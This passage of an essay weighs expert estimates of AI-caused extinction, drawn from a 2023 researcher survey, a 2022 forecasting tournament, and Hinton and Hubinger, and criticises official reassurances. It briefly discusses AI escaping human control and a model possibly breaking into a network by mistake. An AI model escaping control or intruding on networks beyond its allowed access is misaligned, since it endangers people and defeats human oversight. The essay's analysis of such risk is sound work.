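*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of published AI researchers about the danger. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists debated their estimates with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. Individual scientists have also given figures, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

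| Who | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the 2023 survey | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | 5% (median) |
| Others in the same survey | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% (median) |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
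| Hinton, December 2024 | Extinction within thirty years | 10–20% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |

The survey's two answers can't both be right, because a disaster caused by people's inability to control AI is only one kind of AI disaster and can't be twice as likely as all kinds together. The two questions were answered by different, randomly chosen groups, so the gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording more than giving a worked-out estimate. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

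The superforecasters' low number has a different weakness, because they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2022 they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. People who expected powerful AI to arrive late had less reason to worry about it, though underestimating progress does not mean they underestimated the danger.

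These figures show that people other than campaigners are concerned, and that informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions, so the figures can't establish the right number.

The claim that AI may escape human control is sound, and better supported than it was a year ago. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade is compatible with the evidence, but anyone who says that it *will* is inflating the danger. No one can judge the probability of extinction itself, partly because companies hold stronger models than they release and decide for themselves which incidents to make public. Even full access to their records would not show how a much more capable system would behave.

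### Reassurances that go too far

President Trump's assurance that people will keep control of advanced AI needs at least as much evidence as a warning does, and it does badly on the same five questions. His administration wants to win the AI race, so it benefits if the public believes him. He gave no estimate and no test that could prove him wrong, and he did not explain why the summer's incidents should not count against his claim. Rather than inflating the danger, he presented it as less likely than anyone can currently know it to be.

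Michael's description of such fears as a "doom loop" has the same fault. If officials took loss of control more seriously, the Pentagon's programs would slow down, because officials would have to test autonomous systems for longer and hold some back. That gives him a motive to dismiss the fears, though it does not prove that he was insincere. But he has not explained why a model he considers a "cyber weapon" in the wrong hands could not break into a network by mistake.

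AI companies have the same incentive, and their record is mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all acknowledged embarrassing incidents, but OpenAI's executives had reportedly dismissed internal warnings beforehand. Outsiders who see only published incidents can't tell how many similar warnings never became public.
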